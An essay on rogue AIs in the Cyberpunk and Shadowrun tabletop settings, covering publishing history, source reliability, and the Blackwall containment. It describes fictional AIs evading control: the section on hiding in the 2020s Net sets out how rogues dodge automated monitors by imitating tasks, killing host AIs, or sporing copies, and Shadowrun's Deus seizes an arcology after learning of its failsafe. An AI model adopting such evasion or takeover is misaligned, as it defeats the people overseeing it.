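# Quarantined rogue AIs in Cyberpunk 2020, Cyberpunk 2077 and Shadowrun

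## The two games and the computer networks in them

*Cyberpunk* and *Shadowrun* are tabletop role-playing games set in a near future where corporations have more power than most governments and hackers connect their brains directly to computer networks. Mike Pondsmith designed *Cyberpunk*, which his company R. Talsorian Games first published in 1988. A year later, FASA published *Shadowrun*, whose setting also includes magic, elves and dragons. Writers for both games have been extending the settings for more than thirty years, and they keep returning to rogue AIs, self-aware programs that act outside any owner's control.

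In Cyberpunk, people give up a worldwide network to the AIs and build a barrier, the Blackwall, to keep them out of the part that humans still use. Shadowrun's best-known case instead shuts an AI in. An AI named Deus takes over the Renraku corporation's arcology in Seattle, a single building with homes, shops, offices and industry for a whole city's worth of people, and a siege traps Deus inside with its human hostages. Shadowrun, Sixth World's *Setting Overview*, an official introduction to the game, lists the Renraku Arcology among the stories that any fan will tell. The Blackwall's guards have to watch the border of a whole network, while the besiegers in Seattle have only one building to contain but can't simply flatten it with the hostages inside.

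### How a game world grows

A tabletop role-playing game needs a few people, a rulebook and dice. One person, the gamemaster, describes the world and controls everyone in it except the other players' characters. Each of the other players decides what one character does, such as a bodyguard or a hacker. When the outcome of an action is in doubt, the players roll dice. In Cyberpunk, a player adds one of the character's attributes, a relevant skill and the roll of a ten-sided die, and succeeds if the total beats the task's difficulty number.

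A group can play for years from one core rulebook, which is bad for the publisher. The author Ben Riggs calls this the "RPG consumption problem", according to *On the Metaplot*, Särkijärvi's history of how game publishers tell continuing stories. Publishers respond with supplements. A sourcebook describes part of the game's world, such as a city, a corporation or the computer network, and usually adds rules for it. An adventure gives the gamemaster a ready-made plot. Catalyst Game Labs, Shadowrun's current publisher, divides its shop into core rules, adventures, "plot and setting books" and fiction.

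To fill so many books, publishers let time pass in the fictional world. Särkijärvi uses the term metaplot for the part of a world's history that happens during the game's publishing life, spread over sourcebooks, adventures and novels. The science-fiction game Traveller had the first one, in a magazine news column that started in 1979. Metaplot is in tension with the usual promise of a rulebook that the players will tell their own story. New events can also make older books obsolete, which tends to anger the people who bought them. A group may ignore the metaplot, and if its players kill Deus, the official sequel need not happen in their game. Any account of what happened in either setting therefore covers only the published history.

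Some of that history exists because a designer wanted different rules. Särkijärvi gives an example from Dungeons & Dragons, whose publisher dropped the assassin character type in 1989. In a set of tie-in novels, two gods then performed a ritual that killed every assassin in the world. The scholar Curtis Carbonell named this the "godswar mechanism", a story that justifies both a design change and new books.

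In both Cyberpunk and Shadowrun, the collapse of the global computer network seems to serve partly to make room for new hacking rules. In the older Cyberpunk rules, a character could hack from far away, apart from the rest of the team. The designers of Cyberpunk RED, the current edition, wanted every character to have a part in a hacking scene, and with the global network gone, the hacker has to enter the building with everyone else. In Shadowrun, the worldwide network collapses in 2064, and the 2005 edition replaced it with a wireless one. SF Encyclopedia's *Shadowrun* credits that edition's designer, Robert Boyle, with bringing the fictional technology closer to twenty-first-century realities. The writers also built years of story on both collapses.

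### The two lines of books

Pondsmith came to the hobby in the 1970s. According to Rascal's *Cyberpunk 2025*, he liked the mechanics of Dungeons & Dragons but not its setting, and later called Traveller the best role-playing game he had met. His giant-robot game Mekton (1984) sold well enough for him to found R. Talsorian Games. Shadowrun has passed through more hands: FASA closed in 2001, WizKids took over the property, and first Fantasy Productions and then Catalyst published the game under licence. The main releases, with the period in which each takes place, are these:

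| Published | Title | Takes place in | The network at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Cyberpunk (later nicknamed Cyberpunk 2013) | 2013 | a worldwide virtual-reality Net |
| 1989 | Shadowrun, first edition | 2050 | the wired Matrix |
| 1990 | Cyberpunk 2020 | 2020 | the worldwide Net |
| 1992, 1998 | Shadowrun, second and third editions | 2050s and early 2060s | the wired Matrix |
| 2005 | Cyberpunk V3.0 | 2030s | the Net corrupted and unusable |
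| 2005 | Shadowrun, fourth edition | 2070s | a wireless Matrix |
| 2013 | Shadowrun, fifth edition | 2070s | a wireless Matrix under tighter corporate control |
| 2019 | Shadowrun, Sixth World | 2080 | a wireless Matrix |
| 2020 | Cyberpunk RED | 2045 | local networks, the old Net lost |
| 2020, 2023 | Cyberpunk 2077 (video game) and its expansion Phantom Liberty | 2077 | a usable Net behind the Blackwall |

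The Polish studio CD Projekt Red made the video game Cyberpunk 2077. Shadowrun also has a simplified version, Anarchy (2016), for groups that prefer story to rules. Tabletop Sentinel's *Shadowrun* (2026) featured its successor, Anarchy 2.0, in October 2026.

Cyberpunk V3.0 gives a complete alternative account of how the network died. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyberpunk*, which dates V3.0 to 2006, describes its setting as a world cut off from its own past because a corporate war has corrupted all digital records and many physical ones. R. Talsorian Games' *The Cyberpunk Red FAQ* (2019) later classed V3.0 and the 1993 spin-off Cybergeneration as "what if?" scenarios in alternate timelines, and put Cyberpunk 2013, Cyberpunk 2020, RED and the video game on one common timeline. A detail about the dead Net that comes only from V3.0 is therefore not evidence about the world of the Blackwall.

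R. Talsorian Games' *Planning the Dark Future* (2018) explained that RED was late partly because its history had to match that of *Cyberpunk 2077*, another company's video game that was still in development. Readers would notice "if Red says X happened but 2077 says Y happened". PCGamesN's *Cyberpunk 2077 and 2020 tabletop confirmed as being in the same timeline* traced a rumour of separate timelines to a mistranslated interview that several outlets had repeated. Pondsmith denied the rumour on Reddit, and Seasoned Gaming's *Cyberpunk’s Tabletop Creator Confirms Cyberpunk 2077’s Timeline* (2019) quotes him as saying "the timeline is unified".

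The publishers also sell older rulebooks alongside the ones that supersede them. R. Talsorian Games still sells *Cyberpunk 2020* as well as *Cyberpunk RED*, and Catalyst Game Labs sells the 1989 *Shadowrun* rules again as an anniversary reproduction. A newcomer can buy two descriptions of the same network without any warning that it crashed between the periods they cover.

### Going in, and what waits there

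Hackers in Cyberpunk are called netrunners, and their network is the Net. The Old Net is the global version, which the later books treat as lost. A netrunner has interface plugs, typically in the wrists, that connect to a cyberdeck, a portable computer with a limited number of slots for programs. Netrunners choose their programs before the run, so one who fills the slots with decryption and leaves out evasion must do the run without it. Once connected, the netrunner perceives the Net as a place, which may look like a dungeon maze or a field of stars, depending on how the user interprets it. Events in the Net move second by second, while a round of physical combat lasts three seconds, so several things can happen in the Net during one round of combat.

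In Shadowrun the network is the Matrix, which engineers built after a computer crash in 2029 wrecked its predecessor. Hackers, called deckers, connect through a datajack, a socket at the temple or behind the ear, with a cable running to a cyberdeck. A few young people, the otaku, can use the Matrix without a deck, and nobody in the setting fully understands why. After a second crash, in 2064, wireless access points cover the cities, and most people carry a commlink, a combined phone and computer that links all their devices, including guns. Hackers can then reach many more targets, since most passers-by now carry a small network. In the fifth edition the corporations tighten control and divide the Matrix into grids under a new police body, and hackers again need specialised decks.

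Both games fill their networks with ICE (intrusion countermeasures electronics), software that defends a system. The writer Tom Maddox coined the term, and William Gibson popularized it in his 1980s fiction. Shadowrun's books shorten it to IC, but its deckers still say "ice". Ordinary ICE keeps intruders away from data or raises an alarm. Black ICE can injure or kill the person behind the intrusion.

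It can do so because the plug that lets a netrunner see and feel the Net as a place has to send signals into the nervous system as well as read them out, and a hostile program can use the same channel. A hacker at a keyboard loses a computer at worst, but an attack on a hacker connected through a socket in the skull can reach the brain. The card game Netrunner (1996), a spin-off of Cyberpunk 2020, includes a joke in which corporations expand ICE in the standard way while hackers insist that it stands for "Insidious Cortical Electrocution".

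Some black ICE is artificially intelligent, but neither setting treats it as a rogue because it works for an owner and stays where the owner put it. A rogue AI can reach human brains through the same channel, and it has no owner to restrain it. A wall between such a program and the human network therefore protects people's bodies as well as their files. Anyone who crosses the wall with a plug in the wrist risks physical harm that a technician using a screen would not.

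### Who is speaking

Very different kinds of text describe these settings, so the reliability of a statement such as "the Blackwall is itself an AI" depends on where it appears.

Rules text has the most authority because the designers are speaking in their own voice to the gamemaster, whom they have no reason to deceive. But it applies to only one edition, and sometimes to only one printing. For example, R. Talsorian Games advises owners of the first two printings of RED to download a list of corrections.

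Much of Shadowrun's history comes instead from documents that exist inside the fiction. Large parts of its supplements are written as posts on an online message board, with hackers adding remarks, boasts and denials. *Unreliable Narrator/Tabletop Games*, a page on the fan-edited wiki All The Tropes, notes how eagerly the writers of these posts point out that anything in them could be wrong, exaggerated or made up. Another page on the wiki extends the warning to the *Sixth World Almanac*, a history of the setting that also has an in-world narrator, and criticizes its misprints. An odd date in that book could therefore be a character's mistake, a character's lie or a production error. Cyberpunk has its own example in *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the Net* (1993), an atlas of the network that bears the name of the hacker whom later books blame for destroying it. Such documents are good evidence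 of what people in the setting believe, but showing that a belief is true requires support from rules text, or at least from a second narrator who would gain nothing by agreeing.

The video game adds scenes and database entries. Events that happen on screen whatever the player chooses are reliable evidence. A character's claims are only as reliable as the character, and many of those who talk about AIs in Cyberpunk 2077 work for someone with a stake in the subject. The endings are harder to use, because players who took different routes saw different events, and no ending becomes settled history until a later work builds on it. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyberpunk 2077* counts six possible epilogues at release, and describes most routes as leading to a raid in which the hero, V, infects a corporation's systems with a rogue AI patterned after a dead woman. Database entries, the short articles that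 a player can open from a menu, read like neutral reference text and are useful for names and dates. They deserve less trust than a rules chapter, because they often have no stated author and it is hard to tell whether they give the studio's view or a character's.

Designers also answer many questions from fans. CyberNation Uncensored's *CNU JGray+NC2045+AMA* (2026), a fan-kept transcript, records J Gray, who leads the Cyberpunk RED line, discussing a new sourcebook on Night City, the setting's main city. According to a note in the transcript, he had by then fielded 644 questions in 2026 alone. Such answers can settle points that the books leave vague, but they can also keep them vague on purpose. Gray gave only one clue to the identity of one faction's leader, that it is a character from Cyberpunk 2020, and left fans to work out the rest. Comparing the books will not fill deliberate gaps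 like this one.

Fan-edited wikis are the easiest sources to consult, but they can easily mislead. Their editors gather thousands of scattered details but tend to state them all with equal confidence, whether they come from a rulebook or a rumour in a message-board post. They also supply motives, as when All The Tropes' *Cyberpunk (role-playing game)* attributes the removal of V3.0 from the official timeline to a fan backlash, partly over its photographs of action figures. That may well be right, and SF Encyclopedia also points to the generally negative response, but R. Talsorian Games gives no reason in its FAQ.

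## Which machine minds each setting treats as dangerous

NetWatch, the network police of Cyberpunk, hunts rogue AIs, but many AIs in the same world have legitimate jobs. By 2020 some guard virtual classrooms against outside interference, and others assist the five justices of the US Supreme Court. The Cyberpunk Wiki, a fan-edited site that cites the rulebooks for some of its claims, defines an AI as any self-aware computer, robot or program. An AI knows that it exists and that it might die (or never die), and it has creativity, desires and emotions. An AI can meet this definition without being dangerous, so NetWatch needs some other way to decide which AIs to hunt.

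### Cyberpunk's five types

The Cyberpunk Wiki sorts AIs mostly by how they came about. The simplest are dedicated heuristic controllers, which programmers write for a particular task and which have only limited self-awareness. Symbolic analysis AIs imitate human thinking and are good at giving advice, so most work as personal secretaries or online assistants. People design both types deliberately and have a use for them.

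Transcendental sentience is more speculative. These minds supposedly emerge from the Net's own processors through the Ihara-Grubb algorithms, which give the Net its landscape. Nobody knows whether such a mind can perceive anything beyond its own data. If it can't, it would mistake a visiting netrunner for another subroutine and might kill them by trying to delete them, without ever learning that people exist.

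A critical pathway plateau is a mind that arises by accident, often when a network of holographic crystal processors grows enough links. General-purpose controllers on a large mainframe can also produce one. The first, Mark I, appeared in 2013 in a military tactical simulator at the computer company Microtech. Stephen Law took the credit, although it was pure luck. Software-only AIs followed in 2018. They presumably made containment harder, since a mind that depends on particular crystals can't easily leave them.

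The last type is the soulkilled pseudo-intellect, or ghost, which is a human mind copied into the Net by a program called Soulkiller. The copying usually kills the body. Alt Cunningham, who later gives other AIs a refuge, is a ghost. The Cyberpunk Wiki lists ghosts both as their own type and as a variety of symbolic analysis AI. These listings are hard to reconcile, because a symbolic analysis AI imitates a person and a ghost used to be one, often copied against their will. Ghosts count as AIs in both listings, so a barrier against AIs also shuts out people only because Soulkiller copied them.

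The media and NetWatch most often apply the word "rogue" to critical pathway plateaus. The Cyberpunk Wiki doesn't give their reason, but it is probably that nobody ordered such a mind. There is therefore no specification to check its behaviour against, and its existence may surprise the hardware's owner. The R.A.B.I.D.S., the programs that Rache Bartmoss released and that wrecked the Old Net, belong to this type, which probably worsened its reputation.

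Still, an AI's type is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Critical pathway plateaus, like AIs in general, vary widely in personality and behaviour. Some are childlike and curious, and some could pass for ordinary people. Others are alien, or so much more intelligent than humans that they treat people as ignoramuses, and a few show something like schizophrenia or megalomania. Most of the rogue AIs that came out of the DataKrash, the destruction of the Old Net, began as military-grade AIs with owners and a purpose, until the R.A.B.I.D.S. freed them and they mutated.

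The database entry on AIs in *Cyberpunk 2077*, which the Cyberpunk Wiki reproduces, goes further and says that rogue AIs were born in the DataKrash. This contradicts the wiki's own account of the 2020s, in which rogue AIs were already hiding while the Old Net still worked. Perhaps the entry's unnamed writer simplified, or meant only the mutated ones.

### Hiding in the Net of the 2020s

An AI needs a computer to run on, and a rogue AI has no owner to provide one. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, which gives no rulebook reference here, rogues at first lived in sub-processors and relay stations, the machines that pass the Net's traffic along. They were in danger there because automated monitors known as Angels watched data transfers and long-distance links, and investigated anything odd before a human had to. The wiki describes only the fugitives' side, but we can infer much of the hunter's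 side from it. A relay has a simple job, so any other activity on it should stand out, and a hunter with access to the relays can search them one by one.

Sooner or later the AI had to move, and it could bargain with another AI for space on that AI's hardware. A hunter then had to search a machine whose usual AI might be legal and might have an owner who objected. The easiest way in was probably to offer the host AI a better deal than the hiding AI had.

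An AI could also move into a system that had no mind of its own and imitate its tasks. A hunter can't detect the AI by checking the results, because they are correct. The hunter has to know how much processing the work should take and look for any excess. A hunter who guesses wrong shuts down a machine that was working normally.

More violent rogues invaded another AI's hardware and "killed" the occupant. If the invader also answers to its victim's name, a hunter learns very little from finding the expected AI in the expected place. The hunter needs to find out whether it still behaves like the AI its owner knew, and only someone familiar with the old one can judge that.

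In an emergency, an AI that expected destruction could spore. It copied its highest functions into a small compressed file, attached a simple program that searched for hardware, and sent many copies through the Net to find a machine where they could unpack. A hunter then had to find every copy as well as destroy the original. The search program wasn't sentient and the rest of the file was inert until it unpacked, so the hunter couldn't find copies by looking for signs of a mind. The hunter had to recognise the file itself or watch every machine big enough to hold its unpacked contents. The original might still die, and any copy that unpacked started with only part of the old AI.

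More staff and better monitoring would help NetWatch much more against an AI in a relay station than against spores, where one missed file can undo a successful hunt.

### Bartmoss, Murphy and the conscious regions

A hunter can try to drive an AI out of a machine, but Bartmoss thought the Net also held minds that nobody could drive out. Before the DataKrash, he argued that most regions of the Net had become transcendental sentiences. He believed these AIs were the Net itself rather than its operators, and he insisted that he had communicated with them. Spider Murphy, a fellow netrunner, did not believe him and pointed out that most programmers and AI psychoanalysts dismissed the existence of such minds. The Cyberpunk Wiki takes the dispute from the in-world *Rache Bartmoss' Guide to the Net*.

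Neither Bartmoss nor Murphy has a strong case. Bartmoss cites his own conversations as evidence, but if a regional mind can't perceive anything outside itself, it isn't clear what he was talking to. Murphy relies on expert opinion, but experts who had never looked for a mind the size of a region would have had little to report. Bartmoss does seem sincere, because he admitted that he had found no such mind in Orbitsville, one of the Net's regions, and said that this scared him. If he had been inventing the minds, or seeing them everywhere, he would probably have reported one there too.

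The Cyberpunk Wiki nevertheless lists the regional minds among the notable AIs of 2020, including Akira for Japan and the Duchess for the USSR, without noting any doubt about them. If Bartmoss was right, NetWatch could not remove one of them without losing the region, so people would have to get along with it or leave.

### Shadowrun's first three AIs

Shadowrun had only three AIs before the Matrix crashed in 2064, according to an All The Tropes page that its editors have marked as outdated. According to the same page, nobody can write self-awareness into a program. It has to occur on its own, and the most a corporation can do is watch its most data-intensive programs closely. A government that wanted to prevent AIs would therefore have no particular design to ban.

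Mirage is probably the oldest AI in Shadowrun. The Shadowrun Wiki, another fan-edited site, traces it to the computer crash of 2029, which was caused by a virus. The US military sent a team of hackers, Echo Mirage, against the virus, and wrote a program to fight it and protect the team's minds from it. According to the site, the program awoke, unnoticed, through the combination of its sophisticated code and its intimate connection to so many vulnerable minds. Once the virus was gone, the military retired the program, and it lay dormant on an old server that the corporation Fuchi later bought. There it contacted a group of young otaku, connecting with them much as it had with the hackers of Echo Mirage.

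Mirage became dangerous by following its original instructions to fight the virus. When Fuchi ceased to exist in 2060, Mirage concluded that the virus had destroyed its home grid and won. Latent programming then convinced it that it had to shut the grid down to destroy the virus for good. On 19 March 2060 it took Seattle's part of the Matrix offline for eleven minutes. In the novel *Psychotrope*, which covers those minutes, Mirage comes to value people's lives and restores the grid. It fits the definition of a rogue AI because no owner was giving it orders by then, but it was still carrying out a job that had ended thirty years earlier.

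Renraku made the other two. In fan retellings of the published history, Morgan was the first AI to come out of the corporation's programme to develop software to run its Seattle arcology. She became conscious when she met Dodger, an elven decker, in Renraku's system and fell in love with him.

In *Shadowrun Books*, Parish (1991) asked other players on Usenet, an early system of public discussion boards, whether the AI in the novels loved Dodger. Most of those who answered thought it was merely curious. Ian Borchardt wondered whether it even realised that Dodger was alive. He suggested that it might have taken Dodger for an interesting utility program and tried to debug him to find out where he went when he disconnected. Kent Jenkins expected AIs to be the first truly alien intelligences that people would meet, and asked what "love" would mean to one.

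The players also argued about what Renraku knew. Andrew Weiland thought the corporation would never dare to create a self-replicating AI, because it would copy itself endlessly, but he allowed that the whole thing might be an accident. A player who signed as Fortunato was sure that Renraku had a failsafe that could kill the AI at once and that the AI couldn't disable. Nigel Stanger, also replying to Parish, described a game in which his decker received an unusually powerful intrusion program from an unknown "Interfractor". The decker used it to rob a Renraku depot and, as a message asked, also stole two obscure data stores and connected them to the Matrix. The reply was "Thanks", and later that week he heard a rumour that a Renraku AI had escaped. Stanger's gamemaster had apparently let the AI find a home by getting a human to steal the hardware, a method the rogues of Cyberpunk lack in the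 accounts above.

Later writers did give Renraku a failsafe, which is central to the origin of Deus as fans tell it. Dodger freed Morgan, but Renraku had caught her again by 2058. Its programmers removed parts of her code to improve the next program for the arcology, and the loss left her unstable. She renamed herself Megaera, after one of the Furies of Greek myth, and escaped again. Renraku then tightened its security with a failsafe that could permanently shut down the new program if it ever tried to leave. The program found out, took this as a betrayal by its makers, and became fully conscious. This was Deus, which seized the arcology in 2059.

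If the retellings are right, a control measure gave Deus its grievance, so too little control was probably not Renraku's only mistake. The stolen code may matter as much, because it came from a mind that Renraku had just mutilated. Timing is the larger problem for anyone trying to recognise the danger early. Mirage, Morgan and Deus all became self-aware through their dealings with people after they were built, so inspecting their designs would not have revealed the danger.

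### Delamain and the other legal AIs

Cyberpunk's laws have restricted different kinds of AI at different times. After the Fourth Corporate War, a conflict between corporations in the 2020s, new restrictions covered "true" AIs because of the destruction they had caused. Lesser programs remained in use, including the self-adaptive AI in every Agent, the setting's pocket assistant. The restrictions were based on capability, since even corporations that owned true AIs were subject to them.

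By 2077 governments and corporations use AIs every day. The Cyberpunk Wiki mentions Geroi, which the Soviet Union developed to solve its most pressing problems, and Virginia Granchester, a corporate AI that writes some of the period's most revered literature. These AIs do work too complex for simple programs, but they differ from the AIs behind the Blackwall because somebody controls them.

Delamain, the AI that took control of a Night City taxi company and raised its profits and service to new highs, is harder to place. An AI in charge of a human institution is close to what people in the setting fear. One urban legend in Cyberpunk 2077 describes "blue eyed people", rogue AIs that have taken over human bodies and secretly manipulate politics and finance. Delamain runs his business openly, and people ride in his cabs. Being owned by a company can't alone explain why nobody treats him as a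 rogue, because he runs the company and doesn't take orders from it in any ordinary sense. It probably helps that he wants what a taxi company would want anyway. His customers can't easily tell whether he is obedient or just happens to agree with them, and they have little reason to ask as long as the service is good.

The same test appears in Shadowrun fan writing. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page on a fan-made campaign wiki, states that the Grid Overwatch Division (GOD), the Matrix police of later editions, fears each AI as "a thinking mind without a leash, beyond ownership or license", and as a possible next Deus. But Deus would have passed a test of ownership until the day it seized the arcology, because Renraku owned it and, as far as anyone there could tell, it was doing its job.

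## How the old Net was given up and the Blackwall built

Many of Cyberpunk's worst rogue AIs had owners too, until the hacker Rache Bartmoss released the programs that wrecked the Old Net and set those AIs loose. NetWatch built the Blackwall more than twenty years later, after a failed attempt to take the network back. The wall was closer to a last resort than an obvious response to the crash, but popular summaries tend to make it look obvious by skipping the years in between.

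### What Bartmoss released

By the time of the crash, Bartmoss was barely alive. Screen Rant, an entertainment site, describes him as a prodigy who made a fortune from hacking software before he turned twenty, hated corporations, and killed NetWatch agents for fun because they protected corporate networks. His heart stopped in 2020, but a cryogenic freezer preserved his brain and his mind carried on in the Net. A year later, the arms company Militech asked for his help against its rival Arasaka in the Fourth Corporate War. Agents traced him to his apartment, and just before they raided it he released the R.A.B.I.D.S., or Roving Autonomous Bartmoss Interface Drones.

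According to Screen Rant, he designed the drones to break into data fortresses, the protected systems where corporations kept their files, and release the contents into the open Net. The video game's database entry on AIs, reproduced on the Cyberpunk Wiki, describes the same goal. Instead, the drones behaved like viruses and corrupted data wherever they went. They also freed military AIs, which had been weapons for breaking through enemy network security.

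Neither account explains how the drones freed the AIs, but they probably opened the data fortresses that held these weapons along with all the others. If so, Bartmoss's plan to leak every company's secrets would also have released the companies' AIs, even if the drones had worked perfectly. The freed AIs then mutated, which the database entry doesn't explain either. Perhaps they rewrote themselves once no owner was there to restore the original version. They were especially hard to contain because NetWatch later had to build a barrier against AIs originally designed to break through such defenses.

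A letter in the video game casts doubt on the idea that Bartmoss only wanted to free data. It appears in *Chapter I*, a text by an in-world writer named Maria Jimenez, who claims that he put it out just before the release. In it, Bartmoss says the corporations have shaped the Net so badly that nobody can save it. He compares the Net to water that flows into people's minds and freezes there, and promises that one well-placed strike will shatter the ice. Because the ice in this comparison is the Net itself, the letter reads more naturally as a threat to destroy the whole Net. He may have meant only that he would break open data fortresses, since the software that guards them is called ICE. Jimenez hints that somebody suppressed the letter and gives no proof that it is genuine.

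In the letter, Bartmoss also tells readers to watch for the strike that same day, which is hard to reconcile with the Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline. In that timeline, he dies in a corporate raid in 2022, and a dead man's switch, which acts when its owner no longer can, releases the virus two weeks later. He couldn't have named the day without knowing when he would die, unless the switch also sent the letter. Screen Rant's version, in which he acts while the raiders are on their way, fits the letter better.

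### The version that RED replaced

In Cyberpunk V3.0, the edition that R. Talsorian Games later moved to an alternate timeline, the Net crashes differently. As the gaming site GameLuster summarises it, an orbital platform fired a projectile that destroyed Bartmoss's apartment with him inside. His dead man's switch then released a simple virus called DataKrash and a group of hunter-killer AIs called the R.A.B.I.D.S. DataKrash left files in place but scrambled them. It swapped their headers, sent secrets to the people those secrets could hurt, and produced countless altered copies. The R.A.B.I.D.S. modified their own programming as they learned and killed any netrunner they caught. NetWatch shut down the Net.

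The lasting damage in V3.0 is that nobody can tell a true record from a false one. Arasaka had stored clean copies of its own files in a standalone database under its Night City tower, and it released an engineered virus to destroy the paper records that might have contradicted them. A wall would have been little use against this, since it can't correct forged files. A barrier makes more sense in the current timeline, where the main danger is the AIs.

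Readers may still find the V3.0 story presented as current. The video game contradicts at least part of it. Players can find Bartmoss's body and cyberdeck in the freezer, as Screen Rant notes, but a direct hit from orbit should have destroyed both. Cyberpunk RED kept some of V3.0's ideas, including Data Pools, the local stores of information that people use once the worldwide network is gone. In V3.0, these had a "veracity index" to help users judge what to believe.

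### How much of the Net was lost, and when

The official timeline has no single date for the end of the Old Net. The Cyberpunk Wiki puts the release of the virus in 2022 but says Bartmoss shut down the Net in 2023, about a year after the same page says he died. GameLuster's *Future Imperfect*, a June 2020 summary of the history in RED's starter set, says the Net officially went down in 2025. The three dates could mark the virus's release, the point at which the network became unusable, and the formal admission that it was finished, but that is a guess, and the later two may simply conflict.

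According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, 78.2 percent of the Net became infected, all of it in 2022. Screen Rant's figure of over 78 percent within a few months is presumably the same number. Such precision is surprising for a count made over a failing network, and neither account explains whether the percentage refers to machines, data or regions of the virtual landscape. Much of the infected part survived well enough for AIs to live in it. The uninfected fifth was of limited use to people as long as it stayed connected to the rest.

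### Three stages of the same network

Screen Rant and the game's database entry both compress the sequence of events. Screen Rant goes from NetWatch's failure against the AIs to the Blackwall in one sentence, and the database entry introduces the Blackwall with the words "at that point", straight after the crash. TheGamer, another gaming site, makes a bigger mistake by saying that the United Nations created NetWatch to undo the damage Bartmoss did. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline, a treaty between the United States and Europe set up NetWatch in 2013, nine years before the crash. Bartmoss also killed NetWatch agents in his youth, so NetWatch must have existed before the crash.

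The published history has three distinct stages:

| Year | The network | What NetWatch does about rogue AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A working worldwide Net | Hunts them one at a time among ordinary users |
| 2045 | The Old Net abandoned, cities on their own local networks | Has sealed the entrances it could reach, and is secretly developing the Blackwall |
| 2077 | A usable Net with the Blackwall along its edge | Guards the wall |

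According to *Future Imperfect*, NetWatch spent three years of the 2030s trying to clear out the R.A.B.I.D.S., gave up, and sealed every access point to the Old Net that it could reach. The Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline lists this failure under 2035 to 2049. A Chinese post called *最后防线* (The Last Line of Defence), which reproduces the fan wiki's page on the Blackwall in English and Chinese, adds that NetWatch secretly began developing the wall in 2044. That date is uncertain because the post omits the page's footnotes and the same wiki's timeline has no entry for the wall under 2044. None of these accounts gives the year NetWatch finished it.

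The name "Blackwall" seems to be a late addition to the setting. Game Informer's *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077’s Greatest Mysteries* used it in July 2020, five months before the video game came out, for a lower-case "blackwall" that few people had crossed and returned from. GameLuster's summary of the starter set, published a month earlier, covers the failed clean-up and the sealed access points but doesn't mention a wall. The wall may therefore have entered the story through the video game rather than the tabletop rules, though demonstrations of the game from 2019 could contain an earlier use. Either way, the world of the 1990 rulebook has no Blackwall, and the book is from the wrong period to be evidence about it.

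### Retake it, destroy it or divide it

NetWatch had three broad options for dealing with a network full of hostile programs, and it first tried to retake the Old Net. This meant clearing the drones out of every machine and keeping them from returning through any it had missed. Three years weren't enough to do this. Even complete success would have dealt only with the R.A.B.I.D.S. and left the freed military AIs, which had had more than a decade to change and spread.

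Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, the quest director of *Cyberpunk 2077*, told TheGamer that people in the setting "were unable to actually shut down the old web" because there were too many servers across the world. The programs on the Old Net therefore still had computers to run on. The war had also left some servers where nobody could easily reach them, as in Hong Kong. In *Future Imperfect*, a biological weapon killed or drove out the city's whole population, and the network hardware survived partly because nobody was left to disturb it. The Chinese government walled off the ruins. Alt Cunningham, the netrunner whose mind Soulkiller had copied, then used the city's computers to set up Ghost World, a refuge for AIs that wanted to escape the R.A.B.I.D.S.

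Destroying Ghost World would also be harder to justify morally, because it shelters digitised people as well as programs, and switching off its servers would kill them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this troubled NetWatch, but it would have been a good reason for restraint, and a better one than the number of servers.

The remaining option was partition, in which NetWatch would keep a smaller area for people and leave the rest to the AIs. Tomaszkiewicz describes the plan as containing the old web and building a new network for users that would be safe but slower and smaller. NetWatch had already begun by sealing the access points, but it could seal only those that had been found, and the AIs were presumably looking for the others. The Blackwall was supposed to hold a boundary inside the network itself.

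According to the page in *最后防线*, the wall often cuts old network systems in half, which has led to stories of haunted data. Such a story might start when a system on the human side keeps records that refer to files on the other side, or goes on waiting for answers from a part of itself that nobody can reach. If an answer arrived, the user would have no good way of knowing what sent it.

### What people gave up

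Most people lost the worldwide network altogether when, according to Game Informer, corporations cut the general public off from cyberspace. Replacements came slowly. In the Cyberpunk Wiki's timeline, only limited private networks inside corporate parks existed in the late 2020s. A company called Ziggurat, founded in 2030, built Night City's first CitiNet, a network for a single city, along with a Data Pool. Most cities in North America had both by the 2040s. J Gray, Cyberpunk RED's line manager, defines the Data Pool in *Welcome to Night City 2045 #3* (2026) as a collection of media and information that people share over the CitiNet. GameLuster compares it to YouTube or Twitch and credits it more to community efforts than to companies, while the wiki credits Ziggurat.

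The crash broke the Net into a collection of small cyberspaces. The popular account, repeated by Screen Rant, attributes this to the Blackwall, but Night City had its own CitiNet fourteen years before work on the wall reportedly began. The wall probably made the break permanent, because it ended any realistic hope of reconnecting the old pieces.

The effects are still visible in 2077. The fan-edited site TV Tropes describes a modern Net of guarded private networks, corporate data centres and systems with no outside connection. People carry data on chips called shards, which couriers can take between cities that have no trusted link. The site suggests that the DataKrash is why such an advanced society went back to physical media.

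AI research suffered as well. According to the video game's separate database entry on the Blackwall, using the wall meant giving up the major technical advances that self-aware AIs had brought. *最后防线* copies the entry's Chinese text. People still used AI, though. Gray explains that in 2045, anyone in Night City who calls the emergency number gets one of Ziggurat's self-adaptive AIs, a lesser kind of program. By 2077 companies use far more capable systems. People presumably lost access to the most advanced AIs of the 2020s, which were now on the far side of the wall, and lost whatever they might have learned from them.

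NetWatch fared better than almost anyone after the old Net was given up. According to the entry on the Blackwall, it made new tools to compensate for the loss, and these gave it more power over the network than it had ever had. It had spent years trying to recover the old Net, so it probably did not want partition from the start, but it now had less reason than most to look for a way back.

Much of the lost data that people want still exists beyond the wall, along with old programs that nobody can replace. The partition therefore protects the public but also gives ambitious netrunners a reason to break it.

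### A firewall that is also an AI

Sources differ on what the Blackwall is. The games site Destructoid calls it a firewall, a system that decides which traffic may pass between networks, and Screen Rant calls it a giant wall of ICE. The fan page in *最后防线* first calls it a firewall too, but later describes it as a powerful AI masquerading as ICE. Its job is to keep out any rogue AIs it can identify. The game's database entry on AIs also calls the Blackwall "a powerful artificial intelligence with only one job".

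These descriptions can all be roughly right. The Cyberpunk Wiki's article on AIs describes the Blackwall as an AI that closed off the contaminated parts of the Net with black ICE. On that reading, an intruder runs into the ICE, and the AI decides when and where to use it. It is less clear who the disguise was supposed to fool. The rogue AIs probably worked it out, since they constantly probe the wall for weaknesses. There was more reason to deceive the public, because people who had lost a worldwide network to AIs might have objected to putting another AI in charge of their safety.

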